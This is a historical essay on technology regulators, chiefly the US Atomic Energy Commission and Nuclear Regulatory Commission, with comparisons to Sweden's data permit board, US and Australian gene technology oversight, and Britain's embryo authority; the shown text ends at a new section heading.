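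In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Its two chief sponsors, Representative Melvin Price and Senator Anderson, sat on the Joint Committee. The act required operators of large reactors to buy the private insurance and promised up to $500 million of government money on top. It capped the industry's total liability for an accident at $560 million, which was 8 percent of the worst property loss estimated in the Brookhaven study.

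The cap weakened the industry's financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. However, a utility could not have paid $7 billion, and without the act accident victims might have collected much less than $560 million. Shavell thinks regulation has to do what liability cannot in this situation. Congress therefore made the commission's safety reviews more important while leaving it responsible for promoting the industry. Congress also responded to the Fermi dispute by requiring the commission to publish its advisers' reports and hold a public hearing on each reactor application.

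In 1964 the commission asked Brookhaven to update the 1957 study, because Price-Anderson would soon need renewal and reactors had become several times larger. The new worst-case estimate was much higher, at as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission told the Joint Committee in general terms that the damage could be greater than in the 1957 study, but it never finished or published the update. It released the working papers only in 1973, when opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue for them.

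The researchers had ignored many safety features and had no good way to estimate how likely the accident was, so the commission could reasonably fear that the public would misread the number. Withholding the update still helped the industry while Congress was considering whether to renew its protection. The decision to withhold it is better evidence of mission conflict than the Fermi permit, because uncertainty about the technology justified explaining the number carefully but not hiding it for eight years.

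### Keeping the regulators apart

By 1961 even supporters of nuclear power accepted that the regulators needed more distance from the promoters. That year the commission transferred regulation from the general manager to a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the five commissioners. In 1962 Congress authorized licensing boards made up mostly of technical experts to conduct hearings. The regulatory staff moved in 1963 from the commission's headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to separate offices in Bethesda.

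Two legal scholars at the University of Michigan, William Berman and Lee Hydeman, recommended a completely separate agency in 1961. The main argument against this was the shortage of independent experts. Nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the commission, its contractors or the manufacturers, so a new agency might have had to borrow its engineers from the organizations it was supposed to check. There were also still only a few reactors to license.

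The changes probably helped to protect the regulators from daily pressure. The regulatory staff showed some independence from the industry in 1964, when it opposed Pacific Gas and Electric's plan to build a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, close to the San Andreas fault, even though the outside advisers thought the company could make it safe. The company gave up the project.

But the same five commissioners still controlled both regulation and development, and they spent much more of their time on development. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman from 1961 to 1971, published a book in his last year that predicted nuclear power would soon be so cheap that it would speed up the development of poor countries. The regulators also had little research capacity of their own. Contractors did the safety research, mostly in the commission's laboratories, and officials on the development side managed it. If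 those officials preferred to spend the money on new reactors, the regulators could do little to stop them.

### Radiation and the environment

In 1963 the commission hired John Gofman to study the health effects of radiation at its Livermore laboratory in California. In October 1969 he and his colleague Arthur Tamplin attacked the federal guideline of 170 millirem a year for the public's average exposure, which was somewhat more than a typical American received from natural sources. They calculated that if everyone in the country received that dose from nuclear energy, it would cause about 17,000 extra cases of cancer each year. They later raised their estimate to 32,000 deaths and asked for a limit one-tenth as high.

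The commission replied that nobody expected nuclear plants to expose the whole population to anything close to the limit. In 1972 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that 170 millirem would cause 3,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. If harm is proportional to dose, an average exposure of one millirem would cause about 35 deaths a year. The academy's figures suggest that Gofman and Tamplin exaggerated the risk, but the academy agreed with them that the limit was unnecessarily high.

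In June 1971 the commission proposed that new plants keep exposure at their boundaries to around 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the existing limit for an individual. Officials denied that they were responding to Gofman and Tamplin. By then Tamplin had lost most of his research staff, which both men called retaliation, though the laboratory blamed budget cuts and priorities. Whatever the motive, the staff losses looked bad because the scientists estimating the industry's risks were funded by an agency that promoted the industry.

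Another dispute was over waste heat. Nuclear plants carry it away with water from a river, lake or bay, and returning that water warm can harm fish. In the 1960s the commission refused to regulate these discharges, saying that its powers covered only radiation. A federal court agreed in 1969, so Congress was largely to blame for the gap.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, removed that excuse by requiring every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its major decisions. The commission wrote rules to limit the resulting work. Its licensing boards would ignore environmental issues unless someone raised them, accept other agencies' judgments on water quality, and exclude most of these issues from hearings the commission had announced before March 1971.

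Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant on Chesapeake Bay challenged the rules, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the commission on every major point. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the commission's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it. The ruling required the commission to weigh environmental harm against benefits in each case. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that this added about two years to all pending licensing decisions.

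The commission had resisted because it feared delays to plants that utilities said they urgently needed. The fear was justified, but the law did not exempt power plants. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in August, decided not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders not to expect the commission to fight their political and commercial battles. He also reorganized and expanded the regulatory staff, so the commission was becoming a better regulator before Congress abolished it.

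### The core cooling hearings

After a reactor shuts down, the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent as much as at full power, or around 200 megawatts in a large reactor. If a major pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, an emergency system would have to flood the core within minutes, or the fuel would overheat and eventually melt.

Until the mid-1960s, regulators relied mainly on containment to protect the public if a reactor core melted. As reactors grew larger, regulators realized that a melted core might break through the containment. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested in a full-size reactor. Manufacturers used computer models to show that it would work.

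In late 1970 and early 1971, the commission's contractor in Idaho tested a small model reactor with a core nine inches high. The emergency cooling water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The commission correctly pointed out that the model was too crude to show what would happen in a real plant, but it had few other experiments to rely on. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that required companies to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit.

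The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued that these rules were inadequate. Its members raised the matter in several licensing cases, and the commission decided to settle it in a single national hearing. The hearing ran on and off from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The most damaging testimony came from the commission's own experts. Before the interim rules came out, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had warned their superiors that the evidence was too weak to justify the rules. Researchers at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee and at the Idaho site doubted the computer models. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named more than two dozen colleagues who shared his concerns.

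Their testimony also drew attention to how the commission spent its research money. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, had given priority to the breeder and cut some safety work on ordinary reactors. The government planned to spend $473 million on the breeder in fiscal year 1975, about seven times the budget for regulation.

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, also doubted the models and told Schlesinger so. In his memoirs he recalled that Representative Chet Holifield, one of the Joint Committee's most powerful members, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his job in 1973. This is only his account, but it fits what the Oak Ridge witnesses said about pressure on safety research.

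The commission issued final rules in December 1973. They lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, limited how much the fuel tubes could oxidize, and required more cautious calculations. Dixy Lee Ray, the marine biologist who had succeeded Schlesinger as chairman, had already taken safety research away from Shaw, who resigned.

In 1978, researchers in Idaho finally began tests with a working nuclear core, which stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. The commission seems to have been right that emergency cooling would work, although it could not have known this in 1971. The hearings still gave critics a strong argument against the commission by showing that officials had expressed more confidence in public than many of their own specialists felt.

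### Inexperience as a defense

Unlike steamboat regulators, who could count explosions, the Atomic Energy Commission had to prevent accidents that had never happened. In a review of Thomas Wellock's *Safe Enough?*, Hamblin (2023) writes that early reactor designs used a confusing range of fuels and coolants, and nobody knew which design was safest. He adds that the commission did little to impose safety standards and often gave in to manufacturers' preferences.

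Judging each reactor separately was a reasonable way to begin, because there were so many different designs that a detailed standard might have been wrong or might have locked the industry into a poor technology. But it also made the commission depend on manufacturers for information, which became harder to excuse as utilities ordered dozens of plants in the late 1960s.

No accident at a licensed power reactor is known to have killed a member of the public with radiation during the commission's existence. This is an achievement, but it is weak evidence of how well the commission controlled the risk of a disaster. By the mid-1970s, American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 years in total. Even if the annual chance of a major accident had been one in 1,000 per reactor, 100 times the highest estimate in WASH-740, there would still have been about an 80 percent chance of no major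 accident in that time.

The commission's inexperience is a good defense of its decision to license reactors under uncertainty, but it does not excuse the pressure on specialists or the unpublished accident study. Both made it harder for outsiders to find out how much the commission did not know.

Stigler's theory does not explain the agency very well either. Utilities had not demanded nuclear power the way airlines had demanded protection, and for years the government had to offer them subsidies and a cap on damages before they would build. Manufacturers influenced the commission, but it usually gave way to them because it also wanted more reactors.

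### The break-up

By 1974 both utilities, which wanted faster licensing, and opponents of nuclear power, who wanted stricter rules, were unhappy with the commission. One congressman said the agency was "falling apart." Its safety duties passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose creation the industry and antinuclear activists both greeted with enthusiasm, though for different reasons, according to an NRC blog post (2014).

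Much of the push to break up the commission had little to do with safety. In 1971 President Nixon proposed a Department of Natural Resources that would bring together the government's scattered energy programs. The department would have taken control of policy and funding for the commission's energy research, but the commission would have kept its identity and continued to run and regulate reactors.

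In June 1973 Nixon proposed to split the commission. Its laboratories and weapons plants would go to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which would also work on coal, oil and other sources of energy. Licensing and regulation would go to a separate body of five commissioners. The Arab oil embargo, which began four months later, made the matter urgent. In November Nixon asked Congress to create the two agencies immediately and leave his plans for a larger energy department until later.

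The administration's bill would have done very little for safety. It kept the regulatory division as it was and let the existing commissioners stay without a new Senate vote. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this inadequate. Its version required the Senate to confirm all the commissioners and gave the heads of reactor safety, nuclear security and safety research direct access to the commissioners. An internal study had recently called the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate," partly because reactor safety got more attention.

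The senators also wanted the regulators to have their own research office. Under the plan, the regulators' operating budget would rise from $54 million to $125 million, including $53 million for safety research. The final law, *Public Law 93-438* (1974), kept a research office and stated that separating licensing from the commission's other work was in the public interest.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. A budget office memo in the White House's file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) listed consolidating energy research and separating promotion from safety among the act's main purposes, and called the separation "a reform long sought by many groups." Holifield, the bill's chief sponsor in the House, was not hostile to the industry.

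The energy shortage explains why Congress acted in 1974 much better than distrust of the commission alone does. That distrust had existed since the Fermi case, and scholars had recommended a separate regulator 13 years earlier without success. But Congress could have merged the energy programs without giving the regulators their own commission and research office, and Nixon's 1971 plan would have left them where they were. The disputes of the next two years over Calvert Cliffs and emergency cooling probably helped to change that.

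The new agencies opened on January 19, 1975. In 1977, Congress abolished the Joint Committee, and the new Department of Energy absorbed the research agency. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the first detailed history of the break-up, follows the agencies into the early 1980s, when the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them.

About 90 percent of the research agency's planned budget came from the old commission's programs, so environmental groups feared that it would continue to favor nuclear power over other energy sources. The NRC had a narrower mission, but nearly all of its roughly 1,900 employees came from the old regulatory division. In 1979 the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident complained that some of them still had the old promotional outlook.

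## Computer records, gene technology and embryo research, 1973 to 2019

While Congress was breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, governments were deciding who should regulate computers and genetic engineering. Sweden created an agency to regulate computer records, and Britain later created one for human embryos. The United States divided the regulation of genetic engineering among existing agencies, whereas Australia set up a single regulator for it.

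### Sweden's permits for computer records

In the late 1960s Swedes began to worry about how much their government could learn from its computers, and the 1970 census turned the worry into a political controversy. Every resident had an identity number, so officials could easily combine files that different offices collected for different purposes. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 was the first comprehensive data protection law in any country, according to CIPIL's *Data Protection Laws and Freedom of Expression*, a Cambridge University survey.

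The act made it illegal to keep a computerized register of personal data without permission from a new Swedish agency, the Data Inspection Board. The board's translation of *The Data Act 1973* defines such a register as "any file, list or other notes" that is kept by computer and contains personal data. This covered a small club's membership list as well as a hospital's patient records. Only registers that parliament or the government had ordered did not need permission.

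The board had to decide whether a register might intrude unduly on the privacy of the people in it. The act did not define "unduly", so the board looked at each register's purpose, the type and source of the data, and how the people listed would probably feel about it. The board could attach conditions to its permission.

In 1973 the government estimated that Sweden had 4,000 of these registers and would add about 500 a year. By the spring of 1979 the board had received about 20,000 applications and had not yet dealt with about 2,000, according to von Brunken's *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (1979). The total number of applications was about three times the number of registers the forecast implied, although some were for changes to registers the board had already approved. The board handled 65 percent of the cases by a simplified procedure, in which the applicant filled in a form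 and accepted standard conditions, and nobody really examined the application. The other cases often took a lot of work, for which the board charged 315 kronor an hour.

Social scientists complained the most. Claes-Göran Källner answered them for the board at a symposium published as *Personal Integrity and the Need for Data in the Social Sciences* (Dalenius and Klevmarken, 1976). He said the board had never refused a research register. It had even approved a psychiatric clinic's register of 143 patients after the health authorities' scientific advisers found three weaknesses in the study. But it did impose conditions, such as requiring researchers to tell people what a survey was for and that they could refuse to answer. Carl-Gunnar Janson, a Stockholm sociologist, argued that the act was still holding back research. He could have been right, because the board's record does not include studies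 that researchers never proposed.

Handling permits left the board little time to check how people used their registers. In 1982 parliament therefore limited the permit requirement to sensitive registers, such as those covering illness, crime, politics or religion. Anyone else who kept a register needed only a license, which the board issued without examining the application. The number of licenses rose from 8,500 in 1983 to more than 38,500 in 1990.

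The reform mostly failed. The Swedish government's inquiry into the board, *Datainspektionen* (2002), found that permit applications kept rising and inspections fell. Computers were spreading quickly, and it was hard to separate sensitive registers from harmless ones. The board made only 26 inspection visits in the year to mid-1992, and at that rate it would have needed almost 1,500 years to visit every license holder once.

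None of the four usual troubles fits this case well. I have found no sign that industry captured the board, and it had no duty to promote computers. Its workload grew with the number of computers. In 1988 the board told the justice ministry that computers would soon be as common at work as telephones and that it could not go on examining registers one by one. It asked for power to write general rules for whole industries, which it received in 1995. By then a commission had proposed abolishing permits, and most of the organizations consulted agreed but wanted to wait for a European directive.

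The Personal Data Act finally replaced the permit system in October 1998. The act itself set out when someone could use personal data, and it required advance checks only for especially risky uses. The board received 56 requests for such checks in the year to June 2001 and had three weeks to answer each. It carried out 183 inspections in 2000.

The law was still hard to apply after the permits ended. *The Swedish Personal Register Law* (1999) argued that the new act made it illegal in many cases to criticize a named person on the internet. Parliament amended the act in 1999, and in 2007 it exempted ordinary running text that did not violate anyone's privacy. The board still exists long after the permit system ended, and is now called the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection.

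### A committee for recombinant DNA

In the United States, scientists themselves asked for oversight of genetic engineering. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues urged researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee on the risks. That committee became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

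NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. They prohibited some experiments, including any release of engineered organisms into the environment. Each university had its own biosafety committee to check routine work, while the national committee considered new types of experiment and requests for exceptions case by case. NIH could cut off a university's grants but had no power over companies spending their own money, though most followed the guidelines voluntarily. NIH's mission also included promoting the research it oversaw, a conflict much like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

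In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a separate national commission to regulate recombinant DNA. Scientists lobbied hard against it with new evidence that the weakened bacteria used in most laboratories survived poorly in the human gut, and Kennedy dropped the bill. NIH began to relax its guidelines the next year, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only local approval or none. The scientists who supplied the evidence had an obvious interest in looser rules, but decades of experiments since have given little reason to think they were wrong.

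The committee was less equipped to judge outdoor experiments, because it knew much less about ecology than about molecular biology. In 1983 it approved a University of California test of bacteria altered so that they would not help frost form on potato plants. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in 1985, in an opinion by Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had also written the Calvert Cliffs decision.

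### Dividing biotechnology among existing agencies

In June 1986 the Reagan administration published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate, and that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics rather than by the process used to make it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would handle foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes. The frost experiments went ahead in California the following spring.

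Biotechnology therefore got experienced regulators at once, but the old statutes sometimes fit the new products badly. The FDA regulated a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug because the added gene changed the animal's body. It approved the salmon in 2015, about twenty years after the developer first approached the agency. In 2011, the Department of Agriculture decided that it had no authority over a bluegrass engineered to survive weedkiller because its makers had used no genetic material from plant pests, although this made no difference to how easily the grass could spread.

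Dividing the work also caused trouble with StarLink corn. The Environmental Protection Agency approved the corn only for animal feed because it could not rule out allergic reactions in people. The approval relied on farmers and grain companies keeping StarLink separate from other corn, but in 2000 it turned up in taco shells. Investigators did not confirm any allergic reactions, but the recalls were expensive.

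### The end of the committee's reviews

After 1986 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee became best known for gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. It discussed each proposed trial in public, while the FDA reviewed the same trial in private. In May 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, decided to abolish the committee, according to BioCentury's *NIH terminating the RAC* (1996). He kept it after objections, but it lost the power to approve trials.

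In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had persuaded the researchers to inject the engineered virus into an ordinary vein instead of the blood supply to the liver. The FDA later had them return to the original plan, and nobody told the committee. Gelsinger's death doesn't prove that the ordinary vein would have been safer. NIH then found that researchers in similar trials had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. Young notes that the committee's role in safety was strengthened after the death, which made the earlier decision to weaken it look premature.

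By 2018 the case for ending the NIH committee's reviews was stronger. The FDA had approved three gene therapies the year before, and the heads of the FDA and NIH argued that researchers were duplicating paperwork, as Mezher (2018) reported in *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*. *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (2018) replied that scientists had founded the committee on the principle that they must earn public trust through openness. Both arguments seem right to me. The FDA had the expertise and legal power to judge a trial, but it did not discuss each one publicly.

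In April 2019 NIH stopped registering gene therapy trials and ended the committee's reviews of them (NIH 2019). It renamed the committee and asked it to advise on new technologies more generally. The renamed committee has since closed. According to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, members presented a plan for involving the public in research and learned at the same meeting that it would be their last. NIH could easily take away the committee's work because Congress had never given the committee regulatory powers of its own.

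### Australia's single regulator

Australia also began with a voluntary system, in which an advisory committee reviewed genetic engineering. The Gene Technology Act of 2000 replaced it with a Gene Technology Regulator, a single official with legal powers over universities and companies. Some low-risk laboratory work is exempt, and some needs only approval from an institution's biosafety committee. Riskier experiments and any release into the environment need a license from the regulator, who must publish a risk assessment and consult the public before allowing a release.

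Even this regulator has limited authority, because separate agencies approve foods, medicines and farm chemicals. It can consider only risks to health and the environment, so the states kept the power to ban genetically modified crops for marketing reasons. When the regulator licensed modified canola for commercial growing in 2003, the main canola-growing states stopped farmers from planting it. New South Wales and Victoria kept their bans until 2008.

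The official reviews have been favorable. The first, in 2006, found that the system had worked well and needed no major changes, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR). The National Gene Technology Scheme's *The third review* reports that people consulted also thought the system was working well but wanted more flexibility and openness. The ministers responsible for the system appointed the 2006 panel, which makes its praise weaker evidence, but I have not found signs of capture or neglect.

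The main weakness has been slow adjustment. The law applies to organisms changed by "gene technology," which left doubt about whether it covered gene editing, since gene editing can make a small change without adding foreign DNA. Australia exempted some gene-edited organisms in 2019, three years after the US Department of Agriculture told a scientist that a gene-edited mushroom did not need the department's review. The Australian Department of Health's *The Third Review of the National Gene Technology Scheme* (2018) led to 27 recommendations, but governments were still comparing ways to carry them out four years later, as the National Gene Technology Scheme's *Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2022) shows. One option was to sort all work into three levels of approval according to risk.

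### Britain's embryo authority

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new technology. The committee's 1984 report recommended a licensing authority for fertility treatment and embryo research, and a criminal ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around day 14 the first sign of the body's axis appears, and the embryo soon loses the ability to split into twins. Warnock also valued a fixed number of days because anyone could count them.

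Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research, and so did many members of Parliament. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban the research, but opponents later delayed the bill until it ran out of parliamentary time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists quickly set up a voluntary licensing body, which gave scientists several years to show that they would accept supervision. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began issuing licenses in August 1991.

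Creating or keeping a human embryo outside the body without a license is a crime. Each clinic's license names one person who is legally responsible for its work, and inspectors visit regularly. A research license covers a single project for up to three years, and the scientists must show that they need to use human embryos. Doctors and embryo researchers may not chair the authority or make up a majority of its members. The authority gets much of its money from fees that clinics pay for each IVF cycle. This could make it reluctant to offend them, although they have often complained that it was too strict.

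### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own, and faults in these genes can cause severe disease. Doctors can move the main genetic material from a woman's egg, before or after fertilization, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The resulting child inherits a tiny amount of DNA from the donor. A daughter could pass that DNA on to her children, so opponents saw the technique as a step toward engineering future generations.

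In 2008 Parliament banned the implantation of genetically altered embryos but let ministers make an exception for mitochondrial disease if both houses agreed. The authority held a public consultation and gathered a panel of scientists, which reviewed the evidence four times between 2011 and 2016. The Commons approved the exception by 382 to 128 in February 2015. The authority licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and required separate approval for every patient. By July 2025 the Newcastle team had reported eight births. Five of the babies had no detectable trace of their mothers' faulty mitochondria, and three had low levels.

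Progress in Britain was slow, and some women probably became too old for treatment while they waited. But the United States, which has no embryo authority, was more restrictive in practice. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to use the technique. In 2016 a New York doctor announced that he had gone to Mexico to use it. In Britain, Parliament decided the moral question, and the authority gave it technical advice and a way to permit the technique without permitting everything else.

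### Complaints and attempts at abolition

Some patients thought the authority applied its rules too rigidly. In 1996 it refused to let Diane Blood use her dead husband's sperm because he had not given written consent. The Court of Appeal made it reconsider, and she had treatment in Belgium. In 2001 the authority agreed to let couples select an embryo that could become a tissue donor for a sick brother or sister, but only if the embryo was itself at risk of the disease. The Whitaker family, whose son had a disease that did not appear to be inherited, went to Chicago instead. The authority dropped this requirement in 2004.

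Clinics also complained about the authority. In 2007 its inspectors searched two London clinics run by Mohamed Taranissi, one of the country's most successful fertility doctors, on the day the BBC broadcast a program about him. A court later ruled the search warrants unlawful. The case reflects badly on the authority's judgment, but it also makes it hard to argue that clinics had captured the regulator.

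The authority sometimes missed serious problems. Around 2014 it asked clinics to check the forms that made an unmarried partner a child's legal parent, and 51 of 109 clinics found errors or missing forms. Some couples had to go to court to establish who their child's legal parents were. Patients have also complained for years about "add-ons," extra treatments that clinics sell with little evidence that they work. The authority publishes ratings of these treatments but cannot control their prices, so the law is partly to blame.

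Governments have twice tried to get rid of the authority. A Labour plan to merge it with the regulator of human tissue collapsed in 2007. In July 2010 the new coalition government announced plans to save money by abolishing the authority and giving most of its work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes. Most people who answered a consultation in 2012 opposed this, largely because they feared the loss of specialist knowledge. The Care Quality Commission was also under criticism for failing to stop abuse at a care facility. In January 2013 the government decided to keep the authority and look for savings within it.

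### Why the permits failed and the embryo licenses lasted

The number of people who needed approval explains a lot. Britain's authority has usually overseen somewhat more than a hundred clinics and laboratories, so its inspectors could get to know each one. Australia has fewer than 200 accredited organizations, and their own committees handle the routine work. Sweden's board had tens of thousands of license holders, and almost any organization that bought a computer could become another. (Bills to license AI models raise the same issue in deciding which models to cover.)

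The British law also set clearer limits than the Swedish one. A British scientist could count 14 days without asking the authority, whereas a Swedish company could not easily tell whether its register intruded "unduly" on anyone. But the British law's clarity was partly luck. In 2001, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, a court ruled that the 1990 act did not cover cloned human embryos because it defined embryos by fertilization. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within weeks, and a higher court later ruled that the act had covered cloned embryos all along.

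Fast technical change overwhelmed Sweden's permit system but not Britain's authority, probably because new techniques in Britain gave the same clinics and laboratories more to do instead of creating thousands of new applicants. The 14-day limit was also easy to obey for many years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory. In 2016 two research teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and scientists began asking for a longer limit.

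## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975 to 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in 1975 and took over only the safety work of the old Atomic Energy Commission. Its five members served five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party.

The NRC inherited nearly all of its staff, as well as the old licensing boards, the two-step permits and responsibility for more than 50 reactors already running. It also kept the 1973 rules on emergency cooling, which dealt mainly with the sudden break of a large pipe. Regulators paid much less attention to small leaks and operator mistakes.

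The NRC inherited an unfinished study, the Reactor Safety Study, that pointed to those smaller problems. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study, and the NRC published it in October 1975. His team started with a possible fault, estimated how likely each safety system was to fail, and multiplied the probabilities. If a certain leak happens once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and the emergency pumps fail once in 1,000 attempts, the two should coincide once in a million years. The real risk is higher if a single cause can disable several systems together. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown in March 1975 that this could happen. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling.

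Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. They found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than large pipe breaks did. A review panel later praised the method but said the team had understated the uncertainty. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Emergency pumps came on, but the operators, misled by a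 gauge, thought the reactor held too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted.

The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average of about one millirem each. At the rate implied by the National Academy of Sciences' 1972 estimate, that dose would cause less than one death. But the risk of a core melting was probably higher than Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 years in total by then, and at his rate the chance of a core melting in that time would have been only about 2 percent.

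President Carter appointed a commission of 12 people under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October the Kemeny Commission reported that almost the same accident had begun 18 months before Three Mile Island at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor also built by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open there too, and the operators also cut off the emergency water. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent power, and its operators noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox and an official at the NRC each warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake, but neither organization told the other plants.

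The Kemeny Commission found that many NRC officials had come to believe that plants were safe enough and that following the regulations was the same as being safe. There is less evidence for its other complaint, that some of the old promotional outlook survived. Nobody showed that officials had ignored the Davis-Besse warning to help the industry. The NRC put most of its effort into licensing new plants and had no office for studying what went wrong at existing ones, a defect that separating it from the promoters could not fix.

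The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. Carter kept the five-member structure and gave the chairman more power.

### Inspectors, risk estimates and an industry club

The NRC began placing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island it expanded the program until at least two worked full-time at each site. It made utilities train operators on simulators, redesign confusing control rooms and plan to evacuate people within about ten miles. It also set up an office to study problems at operating plants.

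Rasmussen's method came back into favor because the accident had followed the kind of sequence he warned about. In 1986 the NRC adopted numerical safety goals. One was that a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. The staff used a rougher target for the plants: no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 100 reactors, that would mean an average of at most one damaged core per century.

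The utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979 because they realized that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin all of them. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from rival utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant and grades it. The institute has shown these grades to the assembled chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses a company in front of all the others. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists monitoring and conditions on coverage among the ways insurers can offset the carelessness that insurance encourages.

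*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute, describes how it dealt with Philadelphia Electric. The institute had privately criticized the company's Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's directors that their managers were failing, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure evidently worked much better once the government had closed the plant. The institute keeps its reports confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from judging how strict it is.

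The average American reactor produced less than 60 percent of its possible output in 1980 and has produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. Sudden automatic shutdowns, which often follow equipment failures or mistakes, fell from about seven per reactor each year to less than one. No American power reactor's core has melted since 1979. It is hard to divide the credit among the NRC, the institute and the owners, who also earn more when a plant runs smoothly. The economist Catherine Hausman (2014) compared reactors before and after their sale to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and found that safety had not worsened and may have improved on some measures.

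### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors at a South Carolina plant found dangerous cracks in the tubes that carry control rods through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to check their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned one of those plants, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002, because closing early would cost millions of dollars.

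The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31 but accepted a compromise date of February 16 instead of issuing it. When workers repaired the tubes in March, they found that acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick had been holding back coolant at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

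The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. He also found that officials had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman rejected this account and said the staff had made a reasonable technical judgment. FirstEnergy had also misled the staff about how well it had inspected the lid, and later paid a record $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case. But the staff had known enough to write the shutdown order. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the plant's faults had created a roughly 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year, 60 times its target.

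A single decision does not prove capture, but the case resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, since the company asked for a delay and the regulator granted most of it. Mission conflict cannot explain the decision, because the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. Any regulator that can close a plant will feel pressure not to, because closing it brings immediate and certain losses, while the accident may never happen. The newer safeguards did not help much. The resident inspectors and the industry's institute both missed the corrosion, and officials justified the delay with a risk estimate that congressional auditors later found badly flawed.

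### Too slow and too expensive

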